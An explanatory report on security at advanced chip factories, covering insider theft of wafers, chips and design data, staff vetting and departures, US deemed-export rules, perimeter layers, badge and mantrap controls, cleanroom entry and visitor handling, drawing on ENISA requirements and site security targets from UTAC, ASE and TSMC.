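# Security at advanced chip factories: access control, insider theft and the tracking of chips leaving production

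## What an advanced chip factory must protect and from whom

Advanced chip factories make the processors that run phones, servers and artificial intelligence systems. Their owners guard the chips and the knowledge of how to make them. Fences keep strangers away from both but do much less against insiders, who misuse their authorised access. An insider may be an employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer servicing a machine.

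An advanced chip factory, or fab, makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are usually 300 mm (12 inches) across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* lists 90,557 employees, 534 customers and shipments equivalent to 15 million 12-inch wafers in the year. At this scale, security staff cannot rely on recognizing every employee or noticing every missing item.

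### From design file to server

Nvidia's B200 is one example of an AI accelerator, a high-end chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia owns no fab. Its engineers design the circuit and turn it into a layout, a very large file that fixes the shape of every layer of the chip. At this stage the product is only data, held by Nvidia and the software and design firms that help it.

Nvidia sends the layout to TSMC, which makes masks from it. A mask (also called a reticle) is a patterned plate that a lithography machine uses to print one layer onto the wafer, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Some other fabs instead buy their masks from a separate mask house. A mask is hard to classify because it is a physical object whose whole value lies in the design it carries.

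The fab then builds up the chips layer by layer over several months. Wafers move from machine to machine in lots, which are groups, commonly of 25, that share one number. Each machine follows a recipe, the exact settings of time, temperature, gas and power for that step. Each finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, each called a die. The B200 accelerator contains two very large dies, which Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the cost and supply of AI hardware, puts at about 800 square millimetres each.

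In the next step, wafer test, fine probes touch the contacts of each die and a tester records whether the die works. The share that pass is the yield, and a die that fails is a reject, to be destroyed or analyzed. Around the same time, a plant adds tiny metal bumps to the wafer that will later connect the dies to their packages. The fab may do this work itself or send the wafers to a packaging and test plant, which cuts wafers into dies, mounts the dies in packages and tests the packaged chips.

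The packaging plant joins the accelerator's two dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from a different manufacturer, using a process that TSMC calls CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Lockwood describes the newer B300 as having two dies and eight memory stacks. After final test, the accelerator goes onto a module. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, which Wccftech names among the builders of Nvidia's AI servers, then assemble the modules into machines for data centres.

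By then a designer, a fab, a memory maker, perhaps a separate packaging and test plant, and a server builder have all held some part of the product, and freight companies have carried it between them. Each firm has its own badged staff, and the fab's security department has authority over only some of those people.

### Two kinds of theft

A thief can take either information or goods from this chain. The information includes process recipes, chip layouts and yield data. A competitor would learn from yield data which steps go wrong, how often, and what a good die costs to make. The goods are masks, wafers, dies, packaged chips and rejects.

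The difference matters to a defender because a copied file leaves the original where it was. No stock count will ever come up short, so the fab has to look for the act of copying, or for its recipe turning up in someone else's factory. A missing wafer does leave a gap, provided that somebody counts. (Zero balancing, the practice of accounting for every piece at every step, exists to make that gap visible.)

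ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), a rulebook from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists what needs protection at each stage of making a smart-card chip: layout and design documents, then pattern data and masks, then wafers and test programs, then packaged chips. It says that rejects and scrap, which can appear at every stage, should also count as assets. They are worth protecting because a failed chip still contains the design, and one that failed a single test may work well enough for an undemanding buyer. The list also includes access codes, keys and the alarm system, since a person who knows how the protection works is closer to defeating it.

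### Why a die is cheap and an accelerator is not

The value of the goods changes greatly as they move through production. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the logic dies make up less than 15% of the production cost, while memory accounts for $2,900 and packaging for $1,100.

A rough calculation gives the same picture from the wafer's side. Epoch AI estimates the price of one finished wafer at $17,000 and the share of good dies at between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. The usual formula for the number of dies on a wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area and then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

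π × 300² / (4 × 800) − π × 300 / √(2 × 800) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

At a 60% yield, 38 of the 64 dies work. Each working die therefore costs about $450, and the two in one accelerator cost about $900, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of under 15%.

A thief would find that pair very hard to use, because it needs matching memory, a package, and a test setup that only the designer and its contractors have. A few companies also take most of the capacity for this work. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. Packaging can also fail. Epoch AI models its yield at 65% to 95%, and nobody can recover the dies and memory from a package that fails its test.

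Once the accelerator passes final test, a buyer faces none of these obstacles. Nvidia publishes no list prices, so any figure is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, which implies a selling price near $32,000. For the newer B300, Thunder Compute, which rents out computing power, reports reseller quotes through 2026 of $50,000 to $60,000 for a single unit and $550,000 to $650,000 for a system of eight. Thunder Compute has some interest in making purchase look expensive, and the quotes include the reseller's markup. Still, it is safe to say that an accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars and that one person can carry it.

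The wafer's 38 good dies make 19 pairs, and at a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of the range, about 15 of those pairs become working accelerators. At the lower price, a wafer that cost $17,000 becomes roughly $480,000 of product, and a lot of 25 wafers becomes about $12 million. Nearly all of that increase comes after the wafer leaves the fab, so the packaging and test plant, the warehouse and the truck are more attractive than the cleanroom to a thief who wants to resell. Someone who wants to study the design may need only a single die, or even a reject.

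### Who has access

Insiders differ mostly in what they can access on an ordinary workday. The table gives typical cases, though details vary by fab.

| Insider | Goods within reach | Information within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Wafers at the assigned machines | Lot numbers and work instructions |
| Process engineer | Test wafers, rejects under analysis | Recipes and yield data |
| IT administrator | Usually none | Files on any server the account opens, and often the access logs |
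| Warehouse worker | Boxed wafers or finished chips | Delivery addresses and collection times |
| Guard | Whatever passes the post | Camera positions and patrol times |
| Supplier's engineer | Wafers and parts inside the machine under repair | Settings and logs of that machine, sometimes at several rival fabs |
| Manager | Little directly | Broad, with power to approve access for others |

A public document from the packaging and test company UTAC (2025) shows how such access arises at a Singapore plant that adds bumps to wafers. Warehouse staff unpack the incoming wafers and check each lot against a packing list. Only authorised engineers can open the electronic copies of a customer's specifications. An IT administrator manages every user account, and management approves the matrix of which doors each person's card opens. None of these people needs to break in, because their jobs already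 give them access. The administrator and the managers are especially hard to guard against because they run the controls meant to catch everyone else.

People who write security rules have recognised for some time that the rules must cover more than employees. ENISA uses the term "team member" for employees, contractors, consultants, students and outside users who take part in secure work or can see protected information. It defines a "partner" as any organisation that has belonged to the supply chain in the past two years, including mask houses, test floors and assembly lines.

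Few companies publish data on how often their employees break the rules. TSMC does disclose that it disciplined 0.064% of its employees in 2025 for violating information-security procedures, which is about 58 people based on its headcount. This figure is a poor measure of theft because it presumably includes careless mistakes, and it leaves out anyone TSMC did not catch.

### The attackers in UTAC's plan

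UTAC's document is a site security target, which describes a site's assets, the threats to them and its protective measures so that an outside evaluator can check the measures against the threats. It is useful here because UTAC has to name the attackers it expects.

UTAC defines "smart theft" as the planned theft of secured items, possibly with break-in tools, at any point from the arrival of material to the shipment of finished goods. The thief may be a current employee or an outsider, and the category includes people who want used or rejected devices to study how they work. In "rugged theft", the attackers are experienced, well funded and perhaps working for pay, and they will take high risks for goods they can resell or misuse. UTAC concedes that its physical, technical and procedural measures cannot completely block these attackers.

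The remaining threats are network intrusions, staff entering areas where they have no reason to be, and attacks on shipments in transit. UTAC also plans for collusion, in which an employee helps an outsider out of personal interest or under extortion, and for accidents, such as a forwarder collecting the wrong lot. Accidents belong on the list because a mix-up can at first look the same as a theft in the stock records.

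UTAC then matches each threat with measures. It lists zero balancing, the piece count, against collusion, unauthorised staff and accidents, but not against smart theft, even though that category explicitly includes existing employees. The measures listed for smart theft are access control, surveillance, alarms, internal review and maintenance. A lone employee with a valid badge passes the access control and sets off no alarm, so the piece count seems the measure most likely to expose that person. UTAC does count its wafers throughout the process, so the weakness may lie more in the paperwork than on the factory floor.

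### The rulebook and the certificate

UTAC wrote its plan for a European certification system. That system, now the main public source on factory security, is based on the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators must also examine the places where a product is developed and made, but the standard's method does not define how much protection is enough. The Minimum Site Security Requirements set that level. Sites use them to plan their controls, and evaluators turn them into a checklist for the visit. A site must consider every control and justify any it leaves out.

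ENISA limits the document to smart cards and similar devices, including their software, and intends it to protect against highly capable attackers. Passports, identity cards and payment cards use these chips, and one leaked design or stolen key can undermine every card in use. The requirements were not written for AI accelerators, which are worth stealing mainly because they compute fast and sell for high prices. Rules for accelerators might well put more weight on shipping and resale.

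Site certification is an independent evaluation of one factory's security under the Common Criteria. Once a site passes, later evaluations of its products can reuse the result, according to *Site certification* by BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Demand comes from companies that sell security chips. GlobalFoundries, another contract chipmaker, obtained a certificate for its Dresden fab in 2020 after spending single-digit millions of euros on upgrades over two years, and Semiconductor Digest names the chip company NXP as a key driver of the effort. Packaging and test plants are certified too. BSI's *Amkor Taiwan* (2025) records a certificate for three Amkor sites as a wafer test centre, valid until May 2027.

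BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), the fab's current certificate, is valid until June 2028. It applies only to the named site and expressly excludes any endorsement or warranty of that site.

By June 2021, TSMC had these certificates for six plants, covering work from mask design through wafer production to storage, shipment and scrap. By February 2024, it counted ten certified fabs. TSMC has not published a newer total, but its 2025 report lists eight plants certified that year, including Fabs 18A and 18B and five advanced packaging plants. BSI lists certificates from March 2025 for six others, Fabs 2/5, 3, 7, 8, 12 and 14A, which brings the total to fourteen plants, counting Fab 2/5 as one.

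Accelerators from those buildings do not necessarily get the same protection as smart-card chips. UTAC processes secure and ordinary wafers on the same two floors, and its security target concerns the secure ones. Ordinary products in a certified building presumably benefit from the same gates, guards and cameras. The agreement between the fab and its customer determines whether anyone counts these products piece by piece or destroys their rejects under supervision, and such agreements are rarely public.

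Fabs understandably publish little about their controls, since a detailed account would help a thief. TSMC's *Information Security* page lists "Personnel and physical security" as one of ten priorities, with no explanation. Customers learn more. Eight audited TSMC's information security in 2025 and another 20 sent questionnaires, but TSMC publishes only the overall outcome, that they found no material deficiencies. Outsiders have to work largely from rulebooks and security targets, which describe how a site ought to run, and from court records, which describe particular failures. The court records mostly concern stolen documents and cover only thefts that were noticed and prosecuted.

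## Vetting staff and contractors and ending their access

A fab has to vet people before giving them badges and end their access completely when they leave. While they work there, managers limit what each person can access and look for signs of misuse. ENISA covers all of this in section 9.2 of the Minimum Site Security Requirements.

Only part of that section is compulsory. In version 1.1, from October 2023, ENISA requires every site to meet the stated objectives, such as giving access "only to trustworthy people", and to have written policies for meeting them. The security measures that follow are worded with either "shall" or "should", but a site may replace or omit any of them if it can justify doing so. The examples are only illustrations.

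| Stage | "Shall" | "Should" | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Signed terms of employment; a confidentiality clause that outlasts the contract | Background checks on candidates, contractors and outside users | Checking references; criminal record check |
| During the job | Written security roles; access only by need | Training at the start and every year; analysis of logs; a formal disciplinary process | Security briefing before access begins |
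| Transfer or departure | Return of all property; removal of physical and digital access | A leaver's checklist | None |

ENISA replaced version 1.1 with version 2 in December 2025, so a site preparing for an audit now has to use the newer version. TSMC's certificates from March 2025 predate the change.

ENISA lists the criminal record check only as an example, probably because the law on such checks differs so much between countries. A site that cannot lawfully ask for criminal records can still pass if it has other good grounds for trusting its staff.

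### Before hiring

Recruiters need to establish identity first, because a clean record under a false name proves nothing about the applicant. They then ask the university to confirm the degree and former employers to confirm the dates of employment. ENISA suggests checking that an application is complete, consistent and authentic. These checks mostly catch people who lie about their past, and do little to stop an honest applicant who starts stealing years later.

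Local law limits what further checks an employer can run. Under Article 10 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer may process data on criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. American employers have more freedom to consult criminal records, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. A company with fabs in Germany and Arizona therefore cannot assume that the same checks are legal at both.

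People who sign a confidentiality agreement cannot later claim they did not know about their duty to keep information secret, though the agreement does not physically stop them from copying files. It also helps in court, where the owner of a trade secret usually has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret. ENISA wants a confidentiality clause in every employment contract, including temporary and student contracts. Outside users sign a separate non-disclosure agreement.

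ENISA ties the depth of vetting to the sensitivity of what the person will handle and to the perceived risk. In practice, this means vetting should depend more on a person's access than on their rank. An IT administrator who can open any server should be vetted more closely than a sales director, and so should a warehouse worker who handles finished accelerators.

Section 9.2 sets no interval for repeating the checks, which is a gap because debts, grievances and offers from competitors can arise long after hiring. But repeat checks cost money and reduce goodwill, and in some countries the employer needs a fresh legal reason for each one. A sensible compromise is to check again when someone moves to a more sensitive job. ENISA already does this in part by holding employees who transfer from other parts of the company to the same security requirements as new recruits.

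### During the job

Once someone is inside, the main protection is to give them only the access their work requires. ENISA calls for a written or electronic request for each physical access right, approved by the people responsible, such as the applicant's manager, the owner of the area and the security manager. The weak point is that approvals become routine, and a manager who approves forty requests a week will eventually stop reading them. The failure shows when an auditor asks why a person has a certain right and nobody can explain it.

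Training should cover how to handle documents, how to behave in public and what the company has learned from recent incidents. ENISA also recommends recording who attended, when, and what the course contained. If somebody later breaks a rule, the company can use these records to check whether that person was properly trained. ENISA lists this among the factors for deciding on a punishment, along with how serious the breach was and whether it was a first offence.

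TSMC's vice president for human resources sits on the committee that reviews information-protection policies every quarter, and TSMC regularly tests employees' awareness. The company gives no details of how it vets applicants.

Security staff should also analyse logs from secure areas and networks, within local law. In Germany, for example, the works council, which employees elect, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The fab can still monitor staff, but it has to agree with the council in advance on what it will record and who may see the records. If a security manager starts reading logs only after a suspicion arises, the useful ones may not exist or nobody may be legally allowed to open them.

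### Suppliers' engineers

Fabs cannot run their machines without engineers from the companies that build them, and some of these engineers work in the same fab for months. The parallel edition of ENISA's rulebook, which six national agencies issued for trial use in December 2023, gives a site two options. Approved staff can supervise the engineers whenever they work in a security area, or the engineers can become team members, subject to the same security rules as everyone else.

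Escorting a supplier's engineer works well for a two-day repair but becomes expensive over months. It also offers limited protection, since an escort who does not understand the machine can watch the engineer without knowing which log file is open. Treating long-term visitors as team members brings them under the fab's checks and training. However, the supplier still employs them and may know of a resignation days before the fab does. To reduce the risk of people keeping access after they resign, the fab can require immediate notice in the contract and give every supplier badge and account an expiry date.

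### Transfers and departures

Staff and contractors who leave must return everything that belongs to the site, and ENISA requires the site to remove their physical and digital access rights "without delay". When a site suspends or dismisses someone for disciplinary reasons, it must remove that person's access immediately and tell the security manager.

Transfers need the same care as departures, although they feel less urgent because the person is still a trusted colleague. An engineer who has changed departments three times can keep the access of all four jobs unless someone removes the old rights at each move.

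The difficulty is mostly one of numbers. Suppose that a fab has 10,000 staff and that 5% leave in a year, each holding ten separate rights, such as a badge, an email account and logins for particular machines. That makes 5,000 removals. If the fab completes 99% of them on time, it still misses 50. Assuming the misses fall at random, the number of leavers who keep at least one working right is

500 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 48

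If each leaver has ten badges and accounts, and each has an independent 99% chance of being cancelled, almost one leaver in ten will keep some access. The fab can find badges and accounts that were missed by comparing the list of current staff with the lists of active badges and accounts, ideally every night. Contractors are often not on the payroll, so the fab needs a separate list of them. It also needs to change shared passwords, because leavers still know them after their own accounts are deleted.

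After a fab ends an employee's access, that person may still be able to get secrets from friends who work there. Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, an equipment supplier, with obtaining process secrets from colleagues who still worked at TSMC.

Employers also have limited control over where former employees work. Under Taiwan's Labor Standards Act, an agreement not to join a competitor can last at most two years, and the employer must pay compensation for it. Such agreements are generally void in California. A fab can hold former employees to their duty of confidentiality, but it usually cannot stop them from using their general skills elsewhere.

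### When showing is exporting

Under American export rules, an employer must consider a person's nationality as well as their trustworthiness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Department of Commerce, which issues the rules, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS calls this a "deemed export". A conversation can be a release, and so can a look at equipment that reveals controlled technology. Walking a visitor past closed machines is probably harmless, but leaving a recipe open on a screen where they can read it may count as a release.

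BIS goes by a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. It applies the same idea abroad. A company in Taiwan makes a "deemed reexport", with some exceptions, if it shows technology covered by the US rules to an engineer from a third country, but not if it shows the technology to a Taiwanese colleague.

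The controls most relevant to advanced fabs concern gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their newest processes. In these transistors, the gate surrounds the channel on every side. In September 2024 BIS introduced what it called a limited number of deemed-export requirements, some of which apply to developing and producing chips.

Many companies already had foreign engineers working on this technology, and a general licence in BIS's *Part 736* allows those engineers to continue. It covers employees and contractors from two groups of countries, which include China and Russia, if they were already employed on 6 September 2024 and are not on a US list of restricted parties. It also covers future versions of the same technology. Employers would normally need an individual licence for an engineer from these countries who joined after that date. Nationals of close allies are easier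 to employ. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory subject to the rule, tells its staff that these allied countries raise no deemed-export concerns.

The flowchart in *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, sorts people by hiring date and nationality, and assumes they have already been checked against the restricted lists. A human resources department needs the hiring date, nationality and list-check result for every engineer on a project to tell whether the project is legal.

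Companies that use this licence must also notify BIS within 30 days when a foreign employee leaves, giving the names of the employee and the company. They must report whether the person is changing employers within the United States or, if they know, moving to one of the listed countries. This gives investigators a lead but does little to prevent theft. The employer may know only what the leaver chose to say, and any stolen files could have been passed on well before the report is due.

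It is somewhat unclear whom the reporting duty covers. The licence applies to employees and contractors, but the duty mentions only employees. BIS also does not clearly limit the duty to people who saw the controlled technology, although its parallel rule for quantum technology has that limit. SIA (2024), the trade association of the American chip industry, asked BIS to make the reporting requirements "clear and manageable".

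BIS amended its export rules again in November 2026. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers overseas data centres, chip exports and the vetting of chip designers, and includes no change to deemed exports.

These rules restrict engineers by citizenship, however trustworthy they are, so they don't stop a dishonest engineer who holds a permitted passport. Employers also can't avoid the paperwork by hiring only US citizens, because US law generally forbids discrimination by citizenship in hiring.

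### Clearances and protected technologies

The US government does some of the vetting for chips designed specifically for American military use. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits "trusted suppliers" of chip design, masks, wafer production, packaging and testing. Staff who handle classified work need personal security clearances. Government investigators can see records that companies cannot, and unlike most private employers, they keep checking people after they are cleared. The scheme covers little of the commercial market. It does not cover TSMC's production in Taiwan, where the company makes most AI accelerators.

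Taiwan has concentrated on criminal penalties and travel restrictions. In 2022 its legislature amended the National Security Act to create a crime of economic espionage, with prison terms of five to twelve years for taking trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of China or another foreign power. The government's list of these technologies includes chip production at 14 nanometres and below. A related amendment requires some people who work on them to get official approval before travelling to China, during the job and for up to three years afterwards. The approval requirement applies where government funding for the work passes a set threshold, so it may not cover engineers on projects funded entirely by companies.

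Under a 2022 South Korean law on strategic industries, a company that holds protected technology can have key specialists officially designated. It may then sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for records of their trips abroad. These powers are useful around a resignation, when an unexplained trip may be a warning sign. They also place a heavy burden on these specialists, most of whom will never steal anything, and some talented engineers may avoid designated work for that reason.

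### What past cases say about vetting

The best-known research on insiders comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), conducted with the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American organisations between 1996 and 2002. About 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, so even a perfect check of arrest records would have missed most of them.

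The figure is an even weaker warning sign because arrests are common in the United States. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012, from a national survey, that at least 30% of young Americans had been arrested by age 23. The two studies counted arrests differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the saboteurs had unusual records.

Leaver procedures look much more valuable in the same study. Of the saboteurs, 59% were former employees or contractors, and fewer than half of all the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Many of these attacks relied on access that somebody should already have removed.

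People who steal information behave differently. Moore, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2011), also at CERT, analysed 48 cases in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*. Most of the thieves had authorised access to what they took, and many of the thefts occurred within about a month of a resignation, so closing the account on the last day would have been too late. At a fab, the notice period therefore deserves as much attention as the exit interview. Security staff can review a departing engineer's recent downloads and reduce access to what the handover requires, as far as local law allows.

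Like the court records, these studies cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Neither was about fabs, and both concern data and computer systems, so they provide very little evidence about people who carry chips out of a building.

### Four thieves and two hundred innocent people

When thieves are rare, even a very good screen will flag more honest staff than thieves. Suppose a fab has 10,000 staff, 5 of whom will steal something, and a screen catches 80% of future thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and no known test can predict theft this well.

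Thieves flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4

Innocent people flagged: 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200

The screen has now flagged 204 people, each with about a 2% chance of being a thief. One thief has also passed the screen and may therefore attract less suspicion. If a proper investigation takes ten hours per person, investigating everyone flagged would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one investigator. At a company with TSMC's headcount, the same screen would flag about 1,800 innocent people.

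Improving the catch rate barely helps, because a screen that caught all five thieves would still flag the same 200 innocent people. To make even half of the flags correct, the fab would have to cut the false alarm rate fifty-fold, from 2% to about 0.04%.

Defenders of screening reasonably reply that it can be combined with other checks. Suppose the fab checks the 204 people against a second signal, such as unusual downloads, that is just as accurate and unrelated to the first. About 3 thieves and 4 innocent people remain, few enough to investigate carefully. But requiring both signals lets nearly two of the five thieves escape. The calculation also depends on the signals being independent. If the first screen looks for debt and the second for long overtime hours, both may simply pick out people who need money.

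Screening also deters theft. Someone who plans to steal, or who has a past to hide, may not apply to a company known for checking, and current staff may behave better if they know someone reads the logs. Deterrence is hard to measure because the people who stay away leave no record. Deterrence can also make a good screen look useless. If three of the five future thieves never apply, the screen will catch one or two of the rest while flagging about 200 innocent people.

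Given these odds, a flag justifies a second look and perhaps a delay in granting sensitive access, but not dismissal. ENISA recommends the two-person rule for the most critical material. The rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so a thief who has passed every check still needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

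## Controlling entry, visitors, cameras and exits

Vetting determines who gets a badge. Fences, walls, doors and guards have to keep out people without badges and restrict badge holders to the parts of the site where they work.

### The fence and the wall

Version 1.1 of ENISA's rulebook requires at least two lines of defence around a secure site. The outer line, called the detection layer, raises the alarm when someone crosses it. It may be a fence with vibration sensors, an infrared beam, cameras with motion detection, or a guard post staffed around the clock. The stop layer behind it delays the intruder. It can be a concrete or brick wall, or a lightweight wall containing steel bars that are more than 8 mm thick and less than 100 mm apart.

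No wall holds forever against someone with tools and plenty of time, so the guards have to get there first. ENISA asks sites for evidence that the stop layer resists for longer than the guards take to arrive. Suppose a fence sensor needs 10 seconds to raise the alarm, an operator needs 60 to check the cameras and confirm that the cause is a person, and the guards need 180 to reach the spot:

10 + 60 + 180 = 250 seconds

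A wall that resists for 300 seconds leaves a margin of 50.

The sum works only if detection comes before the barrier. If the only sensor were inside the wall, the intruder would already be through when it detected them, and the 300 seconds would give guards no extra time to respond. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging and test company, puts detection first at its ChungLi factory, which has nine buildings inside one guarded fence. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2022) states that the alarm sounds before an unauthorised person reaches anything sensitive, and that the person still has further barriers to overcome.

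With a margin of only 50 seconds, the guards will arrive too late about one time in twenty if their arrival time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. An operator who takes two minutes instead of one to verify the alarm uses up the whole margin, because the total rises to 10 + 120 + 180 = 310 seconds. Such delays are most likely at a site with many false alarms, where operators have learned to expect a harmless cause.

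Distance is also a problem at a large site. The security staff of TSMC's Arizona fab look after a campus of 1,200 acres, or about 4.9 square kilometres, according to the company's June 2026 job advertisement *Security Industry Specialist*. If that land were a square, a patrol car parked in the middle would have to drive almost 1.6 kilometres to reach a corner, which would take 187 seconds at 30 km/h. That is longer than the 180 seconds in the example. A site of this size needs several patrols, or stronger walls around the important buildings.

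A fab's walls also have an unusual number of openings, because a cleanroom needs pipes, cables and a lot of moving air. ENISA requires the site to protect every opening, for instance with a welded metal grid over the ducts. This is easier to do during construction than afterwards. TSMC planned the security of Fabs 18A and 18B in advance and had both certified soon after they began operating. A tenant such as UTAC has less choice. It occupies three floors of a six-storey building in Singapore owned by a property company, so its perimeter includes the ceiling. ENISA includes ceilings and floors in the stop layer, and it requires the layers to separate a site's secure work from any other activity in the same building.

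This arithmetic does not help against someone with a valid badge, because they set off no alarm for the guards to answer. The layers still restrain an employee who tries a door outside their own area, as ENISA expects them to, but not at the door they use every day.

In a later version of its plan, ASE relies on access control, surveillance and alarm response against burglars and staff who stray into the wrong area. It lists none of these against an employee who has taken a bribe, relying instead on internal reviews, staff checks, piece counts, encryption and the controlled destruction of scrap.

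### Badges and doors

Against insiders, the door system has two uses. It limits each badge to certain rooms, and it keeps a record of who went where.

Each person who approves an access request can notice something different. The applicant's manager knows whether the job requires access, and the owner of the area knows how many people the room needs. The security manager sees requests from every department, so is the most likely to notice when one person is about to have access to both the wafer store and the scrap room.

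A clerk who can both program the doors and print the badges could make a working badge for a friend without anyone else's approval. ENISA therefore recommends segregation of duties, splitting a task so that no one person can both start and approve it. For example, the human resources department might set the access rights while the guards hand out the badges.

TSMC's Arizona fab seems to combine these tasks. In TSMC's August 2025 job advertisement, *Security Office Administrator*, the same person prepares, issues, activates and deactivates badges and updates security clearances. This may be less serious than it looks, because the advertisement leaves out any approvals the software requires, and ENISA's rules bind only sites that seek certification. Still, a fab that organises the work this way needs someone outside the badge office to review every new badge and every added access right. Comparing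 badges with the staff list will expose an invented employee but not excess access given to a real one.

For the most sensitive rooms, ENISA recommends a second proof of identity in addition to the badge, such as a PIN or a biometric check. Someone who finds a lost badge and has three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, though real PINs are easier to guess because people choose birthdays. A colleague can lend a PIN along with the card, but a face or fingerprint is much harder to lend. TSMC's *承攬商環安衛藍皮書* (2020), a safety handbook for contractors, lists asking someone else to swipe among the common violations.

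Biometric readers also wrongly refuse authorized people. If a reader does this once in every 500 scans, and 5,000 people each use it four times a day, it will refuse 40 scans a day by mistake. Each time, a guard has to decide whether to open the door by hand. A guard who has done this 40 times without finding an impostor will probably not check the next person very carefully.

The other common violation at the door is tailgating, when a person follows someone else through without using their own badge. Often one colleague holds the door for another out of politeness. The fab can prevent it with full-height turnstiles, or with lower ones that a guard watches. A stricter option is a mantrap, a small chamber with two doors that never open together, which lets one person through at a time. Under ENISA's rules, a site must install automated mantraps with strong authentication wherever it needs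 a full record of who was inside.

Mantraps are too slow for the main gate. Suppose 1,500 people arrive in the half hour before a shift, and each takes 4 seconds to pass through a turnstile or 15 seconds to pass through a mantrap. The fab would need 4 turnstiles or 13 mantraps. Mantraps therefore usually protect small rooms with few users, such as design offices and security laboratories.

ENISA requires the system to log every attempt to open a door, including failed ones. The log can reveal tailgating through missing entries. If a badge opens an inner room with no record at the outer gate, either the holder followed someone in or another person is using the badge. Some systems refuse to open the inner door in that case, a feature called anti-passback. The log is less useful against an engineer who steals from a room they are allowed to enter, at the usual hour, because the record looks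 the same as on a normal working day. Investigators may still need it later to work out who was present.

Sites also need to monitor the people who run the security system. ENISA requires a site to audit its most important processes, including changing badge rights and switching alarms on or off. Only viewing the cameras is not one of these processes. This distinction is sensible because an operator who can turn off an alarm could help commit a theft, which is a greater risk than an operator missing one on screen.

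Emergency exits weaken security because people must be able to leave without a badge during a fire. ENISA recommends a contact sensor and a camera on each one, and TSMC treats opening a safety door without need as an access violation. Fabs in Taiwan must also evacuate for earthquakes. TSMC evacuates the cleanroom at intensity four on the local scale and the entire fab at five or above. Nobody can search thousands of people during an evacuation, so staff should check the stock and the exit recordings before work resumes.

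### Into the cleanroom

Cleanroom suits cover nearly the whole body, so guards cannot recognise people by their faces. Hsu mentions that an intruder might also put on the site's working clothes to blend in. The fab therefore has to identify people before they change clothes.

In 2020, a contractor at TSMC had to pass a cleanroom exam before a TSMC engineer booked the access. On the day, the contractor activated the badge with a face scan and swiped it to enter the gowning area. A gate then read a radio tag and compared the data with the suit. If they did not match, the contractor had to change suits. The contractor then swiped the badge again in front of the air shower, a chamber that blows dust off the suit. If this second swipe did not follow within 15 minutes, TSMC cancelled the contractor's cleanroom access.

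The time limit makes it harder for one person to pass the face scan and another to use the badge later. Two people in the gowning area could still try to swap within those 15 minutes, but they would also have to pass the suit check. The gate staff are probably the weak point, because they may let a familiar contractor through when the reader fails.

Cleanroom rules against dust also provide some security. TSMC banned ordinary paper, cardboard, pencils, magazines and unapproved communication devices from its cleanrooms, so anyone carrying a notebook or a box would stand out.

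### Visitors and weekly regulars

Under ENISA's procedure, before a customer's engineer can come to a fab for a meeting, a host authorized to receive visitors must apply and someone authorized to approve visits must agree. At reception, a guard compares the visitor's face with a government photo ID and records the host, the reason for the visit and the arrival time. The visitor wears a visible badge, and an employee or guard escorts them until they sign out. ENISA also recommends planning the route so that visitors do not see anything restricted.

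Most of this procedure controls identity and movement, and it works well for one or two guests. The escort is the part most likely to fail. A host who is presenting to eight people cannot also watch all of them, especially when one leaves to use the toilet. If a visitor gets lost, the record may show it that evening, when a departure time is missing or a badge has not been returned.

Some fabs keep visitors behind glass, as Samsung Electronics did in 2022 when it showed journalists parts of its Pyeongtaek factory (Asia Business Daily, *Semiconductor Sites with Strict Security*, 2023). Even long-serving employees cannot enter chip production areas unless their work involves production. Glass protects the wafers better than it protects information, since an expert can learn a good deal from seeing which machines stand where.

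In 2020, TSMC gave contractor badges to people who came regularly, such as maintenance engineers who visited every week, so that they didn't have to repeat the visitor procedure each time. A TSMC engineer first entered the contractor's details in the access system, and the contractor then took training and a written test. A short-term badge lasted one month, and TSMC would extend it up to three times a year. A long-term badge stayed valid for as long as the holder worked for the same company.

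The long-term badge therefore stays active if the supplier is slow to report a resignation. The monthly badge requires more paperwork, but it expires unless someone renews it.

Guards will also come to know an engineer who visits every week. They will notice if a stranger presents the engineer's badge, but they will gradually stop asking what is in the toolbox. The engineer spends hundreds of hours inside, often alone with a machine, and knows which settings a competitor would want, whereas a one-time visitor is watched for two hours and understands little of what is on show.

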